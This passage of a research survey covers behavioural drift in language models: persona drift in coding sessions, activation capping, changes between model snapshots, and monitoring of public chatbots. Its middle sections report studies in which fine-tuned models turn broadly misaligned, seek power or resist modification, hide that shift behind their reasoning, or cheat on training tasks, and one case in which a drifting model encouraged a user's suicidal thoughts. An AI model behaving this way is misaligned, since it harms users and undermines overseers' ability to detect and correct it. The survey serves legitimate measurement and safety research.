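| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicts the gap. Opus 4.1 had little room to fall because its score after filler was already 0.88, though Ding and colleagues treat it as a puzzling exception among the Claude models. Llama had a similar gap and kept the assistant's manner in both conditions.

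Drift varied across the full set of 25 questions. In six models with substantial drift, the gap averaged 0.63 for questions about the relationship with the user, such as "Are we friends?", and 0.61 for the coding questions. It was about 0.4 for both preferences and experiences, and 0.09 for questions such as "Who are you?" The models still identified themselves as AI systems, but they talked more freely about likes and feelings. On factual questions such as the capital of France, 21 of 22 models had no gap.

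Some users might prefer the looser manner, but it caused practical problems. When the researchers asked for a single shell command with no introduction, four Claude models typically wrote 1.5 to 10 times as much after a real transcript as after filler, depending on the model and the session. Sonnet 4.6 did not do this when the instruction fixed the exact output. Models also filled in the next tool call more accurately with the real transcript than with one from another task, which the researchers attributed to the file names and error messages in the real transcript. When they counted missing calls as failures, this improvement was statistically significant for only one of three models.

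Long agent sessions eventually fill the context window, so the software compacts them, replacing earlier material with a summary. Compaction did not clearly restore the original manner. Across 169 compactions, with Claude Sonnet 5 answering the questions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 (95% interval −0.074 to +0.019). The whole interval lies within the margin of 0.08 that the researchers had chosen in advance as negligible. However, Sonnet 5's average gap was only 0.165, so the data don't rule out that compaction removes more than two fifths of it.

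The researchers could restore the assistant's manner by inserting an "anchor", an exchange of about 78 tokens, before the question. The anchor states that the model is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user, then gives an example of a one-line answer to a coding request. In a test on ten sessions, Sonnet 5 scored 1.54 without the anchor and 2.91 with it. Exchanges similar in form but about unrelated matters, such as unit conversions, raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16, so any brisk exchange helps a little. Stating the anchor's instruction twice, without the example, gave 2.99. The anchor still worked about 100 messages later, whereas a reminder of the session's original goal gradually lost its effect.

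The anchor contains instructions for answering the test questions, so these results do not show that it reverses whatever caused the drift. It also raised Opus 4.1's score to 2.77, far above that model's score after filler. On four output formats that the anchor does not mention, Sonnet 5 complied 82% of the time without the anchor, 90% with it and 89% with the unit conversions.

The study's largest limitation is the source of the transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the replies in the main session, so the other 22 models were continuing from replies they had not written. Their gaps show how readily they adopt Sonnet 4.5's style, and may not indicate much about how they would change over a session of their own. Sessions from Codex CLI produced about half as much drift as those from Claude Code.

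The results also depend on the judge. For Sonnet 5 across all the sessions, the average gap ranged from −0.12 to +0.17 among five judges, and their combined estimate was 0.04, about 1% of the scale. The judges agreed more closely on how the models ranked by drift. Small samples were also unreliable. In one check that asked five questions once each, two judges both put DeepSeek V3's gap at −1.00. With 25 answers to each question, they put it at +0.44 and +0.54.

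The gap varies as much among newer models as among older ones. In July 2026 it was 0.49 for GPT-5.5 and 0.04 for Claude Opus 4.8. In September it was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 (the highest in the study), 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6 Astra.

### Persona drift inside the network

With open models, researchers can look for such changes in the hidden states as well as in the text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models answer the same questions as themselves and in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They then computed a direction in the hidden states:

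v = average state as the assistant − average state in other roles

A reply's position along v shows how close the model is to its usual assistant persona. The researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

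In one experiment, Qwen 3 32B answered a harmless question in an assigned role and then received a harmful request. The further it was from the assistant persona after the first answer, the more often it tended to comply, though the correlation was moderate. The role also mattered, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant persona but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

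To keep a model near its usual persona, Lu and colleagues use *activation capping*. With h as the hidden state and τ as the lowest position allowed,

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

where v has length 1. If τ is 5 and a state's position is 3, the formula adds 2v and brings it up to 5. A state at 6 stays as it is. Applied to several layers of Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

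That figure may be optimistic because it comes from prompts that assign the model a harmful persona outright, and the researchers used the same prompts to choose the layers and the threshold. The evidence for long conversations consists of case studies. In one, Llama drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this. Like VALIGN, the remedy for framing effects, capping requires access to the model's internals.

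The internal measure may also miss the change of manner in coding sessions. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B's hidden states back towards the assistant end, the judge did not rate its answers as more assistant-like. They tested one layer and a few steering strengths, so another setting might have worked.

### Whether drift keeps growing

In coding sessions, most of the change in manner comes early. Ding and colleagues measured four Claude models at eight points in the first 1,500 steps of the main session. Sonnet 4.5's gap was 0.68 after a single step and 0.84 at the end. Sonnet 4.6's was almost zero after 5 steps, 0.68 after 25 and 0.60 at the end. Across all 57 sessions, Sonnet 5's gap was slightly smaller in the last third than in the first. Restarting a session every few hours would therefore do little to avoid this kind of drift.

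*Drift No More?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in rewriting tasks and simulated customer service. Drift levelled off, and reminders of the goal at the fourth and seventh turns reduced it. However, the conversations lasted only about ten turns, so they would not have revealed a slow change over hundreds of turns.

Errors on tasks can accumulate for longer. Chen and colleagues added up to four rounds in which the user proposed a change and then rejected it. Accuracy fell most in the first round but generally kept falling, and after four rounds it was 21 points lower. Four rounds of clarification lowered accuracy by 8 points. Both kinds of conversation had the same number of added messages, so most of the further loss comes from what the messages contained.

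*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), an often-cited paper, simulates 847 workflows and describes drift that speeds up. In the simulation, groups of cooperating agents begin to drift after a median of 73 interactions, and their task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6%. Three remedies reduce the simulated drift by 81.5%. These figures follow from the behaviour Rath assumed for the agents, so they do not show how often deployed agents drift.

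The comparison that shows the fall in success is also partly circular. Rath sorts the workflows by a stability index that already includes error patterns and the rate of human intervention, so we would expect the "drifted" group to perform worse. The index may still be useful as a list of things to monitor, such as which tools an agent chooses and how often a person has to step in.

### Explanations and the experiments that test them

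One proposed cause is that a model pays less attention to an instruction as more text comes after it. In 2024 Kenneth Li and colleagues found that models strayed from their initial instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Fading attention could explain why reminders help. It could also explain why Ding and colleagues found that the anchor, placed just before the question, worked better than the identity reminder in the system prompt, by 0.15 to 0.43 points on four Claude models. But it can't explain why Sonnet 4.5's manner changed after a single step, when no instruction was far away.

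Another explanation is that models guess too early and then keep their guesses. Laban and colleagues observed models proposing full solutions before they had all the information, filling the gaps with assumptions, and later building on them. To test whether this causes the loss, Li and colleagues took 2,973 finished conversations, replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

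The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, which recovers about a seventh of the average loss. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that require calling software tools but fell by 0.13 on programming, where earlier replies often contain useful work. On pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. Replacing the replies with neutral text of the same length had almost the same effect, so the benefit comes from removing their content.

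Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure overstates the harm done by individual replies, because a failed conversation will sometimes succeed when rerun, and each one was rerun several times. To control for this, they regenerated the later replies without replacing anything in 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B. Replacement still did better, by 0.08. A reply's influence barely depended on how far back it was, and attention inside the model did not consistently indicate which replies mattered.

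The simulated user may cause some of the loss. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) notes that this user never corrects a wrong assumption, though a real user might. Rewriting the user's messages to make the intention clearer recovered much of the lost performance. Early guesses could be harder to correct in systems that carry state forward, as in the trial of the Cognitive Kernel Model, a prompt format that feeds a model's earlier structured answer back to it.

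Imitation of the transcript is better supported as an explanation for changes of manner. Ding and colleagues found that real sessions changed the model's manner, while filler did not. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect as the original. The model therefore seems to respond more to the general character of the text than to the history of a particular project. A more direct test would be to rewrite the assistant's replies in a neutral voice, leave the work unchanged, and check whether the drift disappears.

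The last explanation is accommodation to the user. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, describes an exhausted employee who keeps telling a chatbot that they don't want to write a report. The chatbot has learned how much the job matters to them, so it treats each refusal as a reason to find an easier way to write the report. In Yao's account, every reply contains inferences about the user that later replies build on, and the current message has less and less influence. Yao offers no measurements. Researchers have since studied accommodation in public chatbots' conversations with users who express delusions.

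In Lu and colleagues' internal measurements, the user's latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell between the assistant and other personas. This figure includes some of the history's influence, because a message about shaking hands or a failing test also indicates what kind of conversation it belongs to. The apparent conflict with Yao's claim about the current message may therefore not be real. Sending an identical final message after different histories would separate the effect of the message from that of the history.

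## Comparisons of models before and after retraining

A model's weights stay the same during a conversation, but retraining changes them. Researchers with access to the versions from before and after retraining can give both the same test and compare the scores. Interpreting a change in score is harder, as the best-known comparison of this kind shows.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime, when told to think step by step, fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

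The first version of the paper reported a much steeper fall in GPT-4's accuracy, from 97.6% to 2.4%, which was covered in the press, including in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. But all 500 numbers in that test were prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University pointed this out in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and ran the test on 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". On a list of only primes, switching from always answering "prime" to always answering "composite" would lower a model's score from 100% to zero, even if it could never tell primes from composites.

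Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites, which changed the figures to 84.0% for March and 51.1% for June. The June result supports the critics, since GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite. (The paper gives 99.7%, but its two components sum to 98.7%.) The March result seems to contradict them, because a model that always guessed "prime" would score 50%.

The choice of composites probably explains the conflict. If the March snapshot of GPT-4 still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have identified about 70% of the composites. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two thirds of composites are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes, with no factor below 30. The March snapshot may therefore have identified the easy composites by their last digit and guessed "prime" for most of the others.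 In one of the paper's examples, it wrote that 4,323 is not divisible by 3, although 3 × 1,441 = 4,323.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly that capability differs from behaviour. A capability is something a model can do under some prompt, and behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Capabilities come mostly from the long and expensive initial training. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, is cheap and frequent, and can bring out or suppress a capability.

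The revised paper contains good evidence for this reading. In June, GPT-4 did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average reply to the prime-number questions fell from 638 characters to 4. Another task was to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with the step-by-step instruction, but rose slightly without it, from 27.0% to 32.0%. The June version had stopped writing out its working, and may have lost nothing else. Testing this would have required a different prompt that got it to show its working.

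Changes in format could look like lost ability too. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted dropped from 52% to 10% because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed these marks, 70% of the June version's programs passed the tests, compared with 52% for the earlier version. In another test, the researchers told the model to answer yes or no in square brackets. Compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June version capitalised the first letter of the answer inside the brackets.

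Scoring can't explain all of the changes, however. GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6% of 1,506 survey questions in March and on 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all of them in June but changed its opinion on 27%. Two runs of the March GPT-3.5 snapshot disagreed on 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June snapshot disagreed on 7.0%, so the change between snapshots was much larger than run-to-run variation.

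Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later wrote that behaviour had changed but there was no evidence of lost capability, and that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same results. Even so, a company's software stops working if it can only process bare code and the model adds the formatting marks.

### Successive releases of open models

Comparing two snapshots can't show how much retraining usually changes a score. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive releases from each of four families of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They used five benchmarks for truthfulness, fairness and safety, with 200 questions from each and three prompt templates. The eight transitions between successive releases, two per family, give 40 changes in score across the five benchmarks.

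The scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points, ignoring direction. The later release scored lower in 19 of the 40 cases (47.5%). The truthfulness score fell from 51.3% to 24.7% between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, and a fairness score rose from 30.3% to 65.0% between the second and third Gemma models. The average change was under 4 points for Mistral and over 11 for Qwen.

To estimate how much of this change was noise, the researchers treated the three releases in each family as equally good, pooled their results, and simulated new scores at the pooled rate. The simulated scores changed by 2.2 points on average, so the observed changes were 3.6 times as large.

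Fan and colleagues call this ratio descriptive rather than a significance test, because the simulation treats every score as independent and the real scores are not. All the models answered the same 200 questions, which makes the real differences less noisy than the simulated ones, but the three templates were tried on the same model, which makes the real differences noisier. The middle release of each family also counts in both of that family's steps. A paired test would account for some of this dependence, but it needs the individual answers, and the researchers had kept only the totals.

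As with the prime numbers, the way the models were tested may have affected the scores. Replies were limited to 64 tokens, even under the template that asked for reasoning first, so a wordier new release might lose marks because its answer was cut off. Four of the five benchmarks were also non-standard versions. Some of the newer models were larger than their predecessors, though the average change was still 7.7 points when the size stayed the same. The results suggest what could happen to a user whose alias moves to the next release, but because the models compared are acknowledged to be different and have different names, they don't show a service changing under a fixed name.

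Values can also change between releases. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) measured the value profiles of successive GPT, Qwen and Llama models and found that they became more tightly clustered over the generations. Training a raw text predictor to be an assistant narrowed the cluster and moved its centre, in different directions for different models. A later release may therefore be more consistent than an earlier one but hold different values. Naser (2026), in *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications*, tracked moral values across released versions of 14 models. Kaplan objects that neither Naser nor Chen, Zaharia and Zou state the smallest change their measurements could have detected.

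### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

Kaplan's complaint matters most for rare behaviour. Researchers often report that under 1% of a retrained model's answers are misaligned, meaning they go against what its developers intended, for example by seeking power or helping with a crime. Distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version, but many studies ask the same handful of questions repeatedly.

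In October 2026 Kaplan published a test designed to give results with a stated precision, and tried it on two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which cannot. One set of 30 questions, or "stems", asks whether the model would turn down resources, access or autonomy that its task does not require. Another 30 ask whether it would accept being stopped or modified by its operator. Each stem has six paraphrases, for 180 prompts per set. Another 35 prompts are harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, classifies each reply as aligned or not.

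Kaplan chose the first two sets after a trial run that covered seven traits. In that run, the overall score of a harmfully trained Qwen fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while its score on self-interest fell by about 18. An average over many traits can therefore hide a large change in one of them. Selecting the trait that changed most also tends to exaggerate the size of the change, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiments, in which the corresponding drop was 12 points.

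To produce drift of a known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions with answers. In one version all the answers were correct. In the others, subtly harmful answers to the same questions replaced a share of them, from 1% up to 100%. The measure is

shift = share of aligned answers after training on the mixture − share after training on correct answers only

Subtracting the results of the version trained on correct answers matters because fine-tuning itself has side effects. Training on correct medical advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's by 31 points with its reasoning off. These comparisons were not planned, but they agree with Qi and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. A company that trains a model on its own harmless customer-service records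 might unknowingly make it refuse fewer harmful requests.

As a null test, Kaplan sampled all 40 combinations of model, training and settings twice. On the self-interest questions, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. The classifier contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise, so adding questions would improve precision far more than improving the classifier. With 30 stems, the smallest shift the test could reliably detect was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on. It was between about 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama, because those answers varied more.

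The table gives the results for self-interest, in percentage points, and for two related measures. Kaplan did not train Llama on mixtures below 75%.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift, Qwen with reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Shift, Qwen with reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Shift, Llama | | | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
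| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Qwen's internal power-seeking reading, as a share of its full shift | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, the default setting, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of its training answers were harmful. At 75%, Kaplan could put any remaining shift within 3 points either way. With reasoning off, the same weights produced steadily different behaviour as the share of harmful answers rose. At 75%, the model gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time with reasoning and 57% without it, so testing only the default setting would have missed the shift.

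The internal readings come from code published by Nghiem and colleagues. For each trait, the code finds a direction in the hidden states, much as Lu and colleagues did for the assistant persona, and measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model along it. As the harmful share increased, these readings rose much as the traits did in answers given without reasoning. This is good evidence that the model had learned the change and that reasoning kept it from showing in the answers.

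These readings would be misleading on their own, though. Training on correct advice shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful content, but it did not make the model's answers about self-interest any less aligned. An internal reading can show that a model has changed, but researchers need to compare it with the reading from a harmlessly fine-tuned model to tell whether the change is harmful.

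### How reasoning kept the shift out of the answers

Very little reasoning was needed to reduce the shift. When Kaplan capped Qwen's reasoning at 256 tokens, the shift at 75% harmful fell from 21 points to 5, although the cap cut off most of the reasoning before the model had finished. At 100% harmful, the same cap halved the shift, and longer reasoning reduced it only slightly more.

Kaplan then replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of meaningless filler, either repeated dots or a repeated sentence about thinking carefully. At 75% harmful, the shift was 23 points with nothing before the answer, 15 with either filler, and 5 with the model's own reasoning. Filler seems to have reduced the shift nearly half as much as real reasoning did, but the evidence is thin. Only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was statistically significant, and Kaplan added them after seeing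 the data. An earlier attempt with meaningful filler had failed because, after a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, most of the answers were about the trip.

The model may have reasoned its way to a bad conclusion and then given an acceptable answer, which would be worrying. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in 40% to 80% of the misaligned responses of a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. Kaplan found it in 6 of 349 replies in the 75% harmful condition. In the 100% condition, most mismatches between reasoning and answer went the other way, with 22 of 335 replies giving a misaligned answer after sound reasoning.

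Kaplan suggests that the fine-tuning may have mainly changed how Qwen answers directly, since the training examples contained no reasoning. Any reasoning phase, even a row of dots, would then partly restore the model's old behaviour. Reasoning might also restore some of the influence of the original safety training, which would explain why real reasoning worked better than filler. A ceiling effect explains part of the result, because reasoning raised the aligned share of even the harmless version's answers from 84% to 97%, leaving less room for differences. However, this effect is too small to explain a shift of 30 points. Fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included would test the first explanation directly.

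The hiding may also have been less complete than it looks. Some of Qwen's replies ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, and in the main experiments Kaplan discarded these and asked again. When he cut long reasoning short and made the model answer, a shift of about 4 points remained at 75% harmful.

Putting harmful examples in the conversation did not have the effect that training on them did. Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges before each question, written as though the unmodified Qwen had given the answers. Qwen's self-interest score stayed within a point of its score after correct examples. However, the model left 55 of 790 replies unfinished, compared with none after the correct examples.

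These experiments cover two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, mostly with one training run for each mixture, and Kaplan induced the drift on purpose. The shift appeared somewhere between 75% and 90%, but that threshold could well differ in a larger model or with other data. The experiments show that reasoning can hide a shift, but not how often public services undergo one, since no provider would knowingly train on thousands of harmful medical answers. Real updates can still have unwanted effects. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o made it sycophantic, and the model that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied had learned to cheat in real training environments for coding. Further safety training on chat prompts made that model look aligned in chat, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks.

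### Why narrow training changes unrelated behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour in unrelated areas, as when a model trained on bad medical answers expresses a desire for more computing resources. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the standard example. Models fine-tuned on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code went on to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, for instance by asserting that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It largely disappeared when the requests presented the same code as material for a security course, so the model seems to learn from what the code implies about whoever would write it.

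According to the leading account, a model's initial training gives it internal features that represent the many kinds of people described in the training text, including villains and frauds. Strengthening a feature for malicious characters may be the quickest way for the model to learn to write code with hidden security flaws, and that feature then affects everything else the model writes.

Experiments on hidden states support this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions that were shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful training and were present in the model before any of them. Removing these directions from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had had no harmful training raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. Removing them from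 the weight updates instead left the rate at 26.6%, so training can apparently produce the same persona through other weight changes.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for the source of such features. The closest matches were stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from the same content did. A model may learn about villains from stories but start to act like one only when it is trained to give a villain's words as its own answers.

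A second account is that general misbehaviour may be easier to learn than narrow misbehaviour, as Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. A model can fit a set of bad medical answers by learning the narrow rule "give bad advice about medicine" or the general rule "give bad advice". According to Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post about the work, the general rule fitted the training data better and held up better when the researchers disturbed the model. The two accounts are compatible, since a ready-made persona would be one reason why the general rule is easy to learn.

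Kaplan prefers a third view, from Giordani (2025), in which fine-tuning weakens a model's existing alignment. That fits the weaker refusals after harmless training. It can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in a base model, which had no safety training to lose. The base model gave misaligned answers more often than the assistant version. The researchers advise caution about the exact rates, though, because harmful answers and insecure code were hard to tell apart in that test.

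None of these accounts predicts by itself which questions will be affected. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers from models trained on code when they asked for replies in a Python template, so resemblance to the training data seems to matter. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's hidden states on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. An evaluator with access to the weights might therefore be able to choose in advance the questions most likely to reveal misalignment.

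The effect's existence is better established than its size. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which at least 75% of the training examples had to contain insecure code before broad misalignment appeared. Such a threshold may depend on how misalignment is measured, since Kaplan's Qwen model showed a threshold with reasoning on but almost none with reasoning off.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it brittle. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths while preserving the meaning, the quick recovery disappeared, and the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Comparisons of two fine-tunes therefore need to match such surface features, as Kaplan did for length and tone in a second experiment, on financial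 advice. Fine-tuning on risky rather than prudent advice moved Llama's self-interest score by 41 points. Qwen's moved by only 6 with reasoning on, and that result was no longer significant once Kaplan excluded replies that took no position.

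## Repeated observation of services in public use

Kaplan knew how his models had changed because he had retrained them himself. People who use a hosted service can't see its weights and often don't know when the provider changes them. But they can ask the service the same questions repeatedly over weeks or months and compare the answers.

### Political questions over several months

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions about the US presidential election, most of them almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024 (*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*). They wrote 573 questions and put each in 22 forms, for example by adding "I am a Democrat". Eight models had no internet access, one had built-in search, and three were agents that the researchers connected to Google Search. The study cost about $33,000,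 plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google.

The researchers chose two kinds of question to help distinguish a change in the service from a change in the world. Answers about how presidential elections work should stay the same all season, while answers about who will win may change with the news. A model without internet access can't get the news, so a lasting change in its answers to either kind of question must come from the service or the researchers' own software.

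To compare such varied answers, Cen and colleagues turned each one into an embedding and measured how far it was from the model's average answer to the same question:

distance on day t = 1 − cos(answer on day t, average answer over the whole period)

A lasting jump in this distance suggests a sudden change in the service. But the measure can miss a change that happens halfway through the study. If a model gave one answer until 17 September and another from then on, the average would lie midway between the two. Both answers would be equally far from it, so the distance would not jump. The size of a jump therefore depends on when the answers changed as well as how much.

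The charts show some gradual drift and sudden, lasting changes on three dates. The change on 2 October appeared only for GPT-4o and has a known cause: OpenAI moved the `gpt-4o` alias from its May snapshot to its August one between 2 and 3 October. Cen and colleagues found no clear cause for the changes on 3 and 24 September.

The step on 3 September may not have come from the services. It affected several Claude and GPT models at once, and competing companies would have little reason to update their models on the same day. The researchers were also calling two of the Claude models by dated snapshots, which are meant to stay fixed. The step was prominent in some categories of question, such as predictions, and absent from others. The study's Perplexity queries switched to a new model name that day, so somebody was probably editing the query software. A small accidental change to the instructions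 or to some of the questions would produce the same pattern.

The changes in wording were slight. Before 3 September, a typical answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the vote by gender said that Kamala Harris was not currently the Democratic nominee. Afterwards, a typical answer said that nobody had confirmed Harris and Trump as the nominees. In both answers, the model declined to predict the vote.

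The researchers also found that offline models varied irregularly from day to day at a temperature of zero, Gemini 1.0 Pro more than Claude 3 Haiku, and could not explain why. One possible cause is the batch effects that Thinking Machines Lab has since demonstrated. To save money, the researchers cut every reply off after 128 tokens, and many replies from the agents with search had only restated the question by then. As a result, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search seemed to have none of the steps that appeared without search.

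Nogueira and colleagues followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for longer in *Changing Tunes* (2026). Every week for 36 weeks, they asked 200 questions on 12 political topics, based on real changes in regulation. The answers stayed mostly neutral but moved slightly to the right and became more hedged. The abstract reports that shifts "often" coincided with new releases, but gives no count. Because releases are frequent, a count would need to be compared with the number expected by chance. If a provider released something in one week out of three, about a third of all shifts would fall in a release week even if the two were unrelated. A shift that follows a release may also only show that the new model differs from the old one, as successive open models do.

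### Two runs a day for thirty days

Cen and colleagues used APIs because chat apps limited the number of messages and adapted their replies to a user's earlier chats. Vasilyev (2026) tested the apps themselves, with far fewer questions, in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, he used five configurations: Mistral's Vibe in its Think mode, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort levels, High and Max.

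One prompt listed 40 actions of the last four US administrations. The chatbot had to score the effect of each on the country over 50 years, from −5 to +5, with a confidence from 1 to 5 and a comment of at most 100 characters. A second prompt asked for scores from 1 to 5 for 15 hypothetical reforms, such as changes to housing policy. Vasilyev ran both prompts twice a day on each configuration, using a fresh temporary chat each time, and collected 16,500 judgments. The second run immediately followed the first and listed the items in the same order, but the order changed every day.

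This design gives a null test for every day of the study. Vasilyev compared the scores with

difference at d days = average of |score on day t + d − score on day t|

When d = 0, the formula compares the two runs from the same day. The table gives the results for the presidential actions, in points on the scale from −5 to +5.

| Comparison | Claude and Gemini | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs on the same day | 0.27 to 0.39 | 0.55 |
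| Increase from the same day to the next day | 0.08 to 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Further increase by 25 days | 0.06 to 0.14 | about 0.33 |
| Total difference at 25 days | 0.46 to 0.62 | about 1.0 |

Vasilyev attributes the increase on the next day mainly to the new order of the items. One more day of news should hardly affect judgments of events that happened months or years earlier, and the increase appeared in every configuration. If he is right, the increase is a case of wording sensitivity, and anyone who changed the order between two dates could mistake it for drift. The design can't fully separate the effect of the new order from the effect of a day passing. A third daily run with a different order would have done so.

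The order effect is larger than the increases suggest, because independent sources of variation add up as squares. Suppose two runs on the same day differ by 0.30 and runs on consecutive days by 0.40. If the variation is roughly bell-shaped, the new order alone would account for a difference of

√(0.40² − 0.30²) = 0.26

which is nearly as large as the run-to-run variation. The same reasoning applies to the further increase over 25 days, so slow drift was also less negligible than 0.06 to 0.14 points implies. But the 25-day figures are imprecise. A 30-day study has only five pairs of days that are 25 days apart, and in two of those pairs Opus 5 was behaving unusually on the earlier day, as described below.

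Scores differed more between chatbots than they did for the same chatbot a month apart. On the same day, pairs of configurations differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, except for the two Opus settings, which differed by 0.38. Even so, two configurations gave opposite signs to the same action in only 4.3% of same-day comparisons. Two runs of the same configuration did so less than 1% of the time for Claude, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini. All five configurations ranked the four administrations in the same order.

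The reasons in the comments were also fairly stable. Vasilyev ranked one model's comments by their similarity to another model's comments on a given item. For every pair of models, a comment on the same item ranked above a comment on a different item at least 86.5% of the time. Part of this result is trivial, since two comments about the same law will probably share words from its name.

### Three changes within the month

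Most of Mistral's increase over 25 days came from one sudden change, and Vasilyev found two temporary changes in Claude models. For each service, the table compares the days when it behaved differently with other days, which for Opus 5 are those before 22 September.

| Service | Measure | Other days | Changed days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Characters per comment | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | How contested it rated the reforms | 3.78 | 3.49 |
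| Sonnet 5 | Actions scored zero | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Mistral | Characters per comment on actions | 30.8 | 89.5 |
| Mistral | Average size of action scores, ignoring sign | 3.20 | 2.50 |
| Mistral | Confidence in action scores | 4.05 | 2.92 |
| Opus 5, High | Actions scored zero | 0.3% | 8.0% |
| Opus 5, High | Confidence in action scores | 3.16 | 2.68 |
| Opus 5, Max | Actions scored zero | 2.5% | 14.3% |
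| Opus 5, Max | Confidence in action scores | 3.00 | 2.56 |

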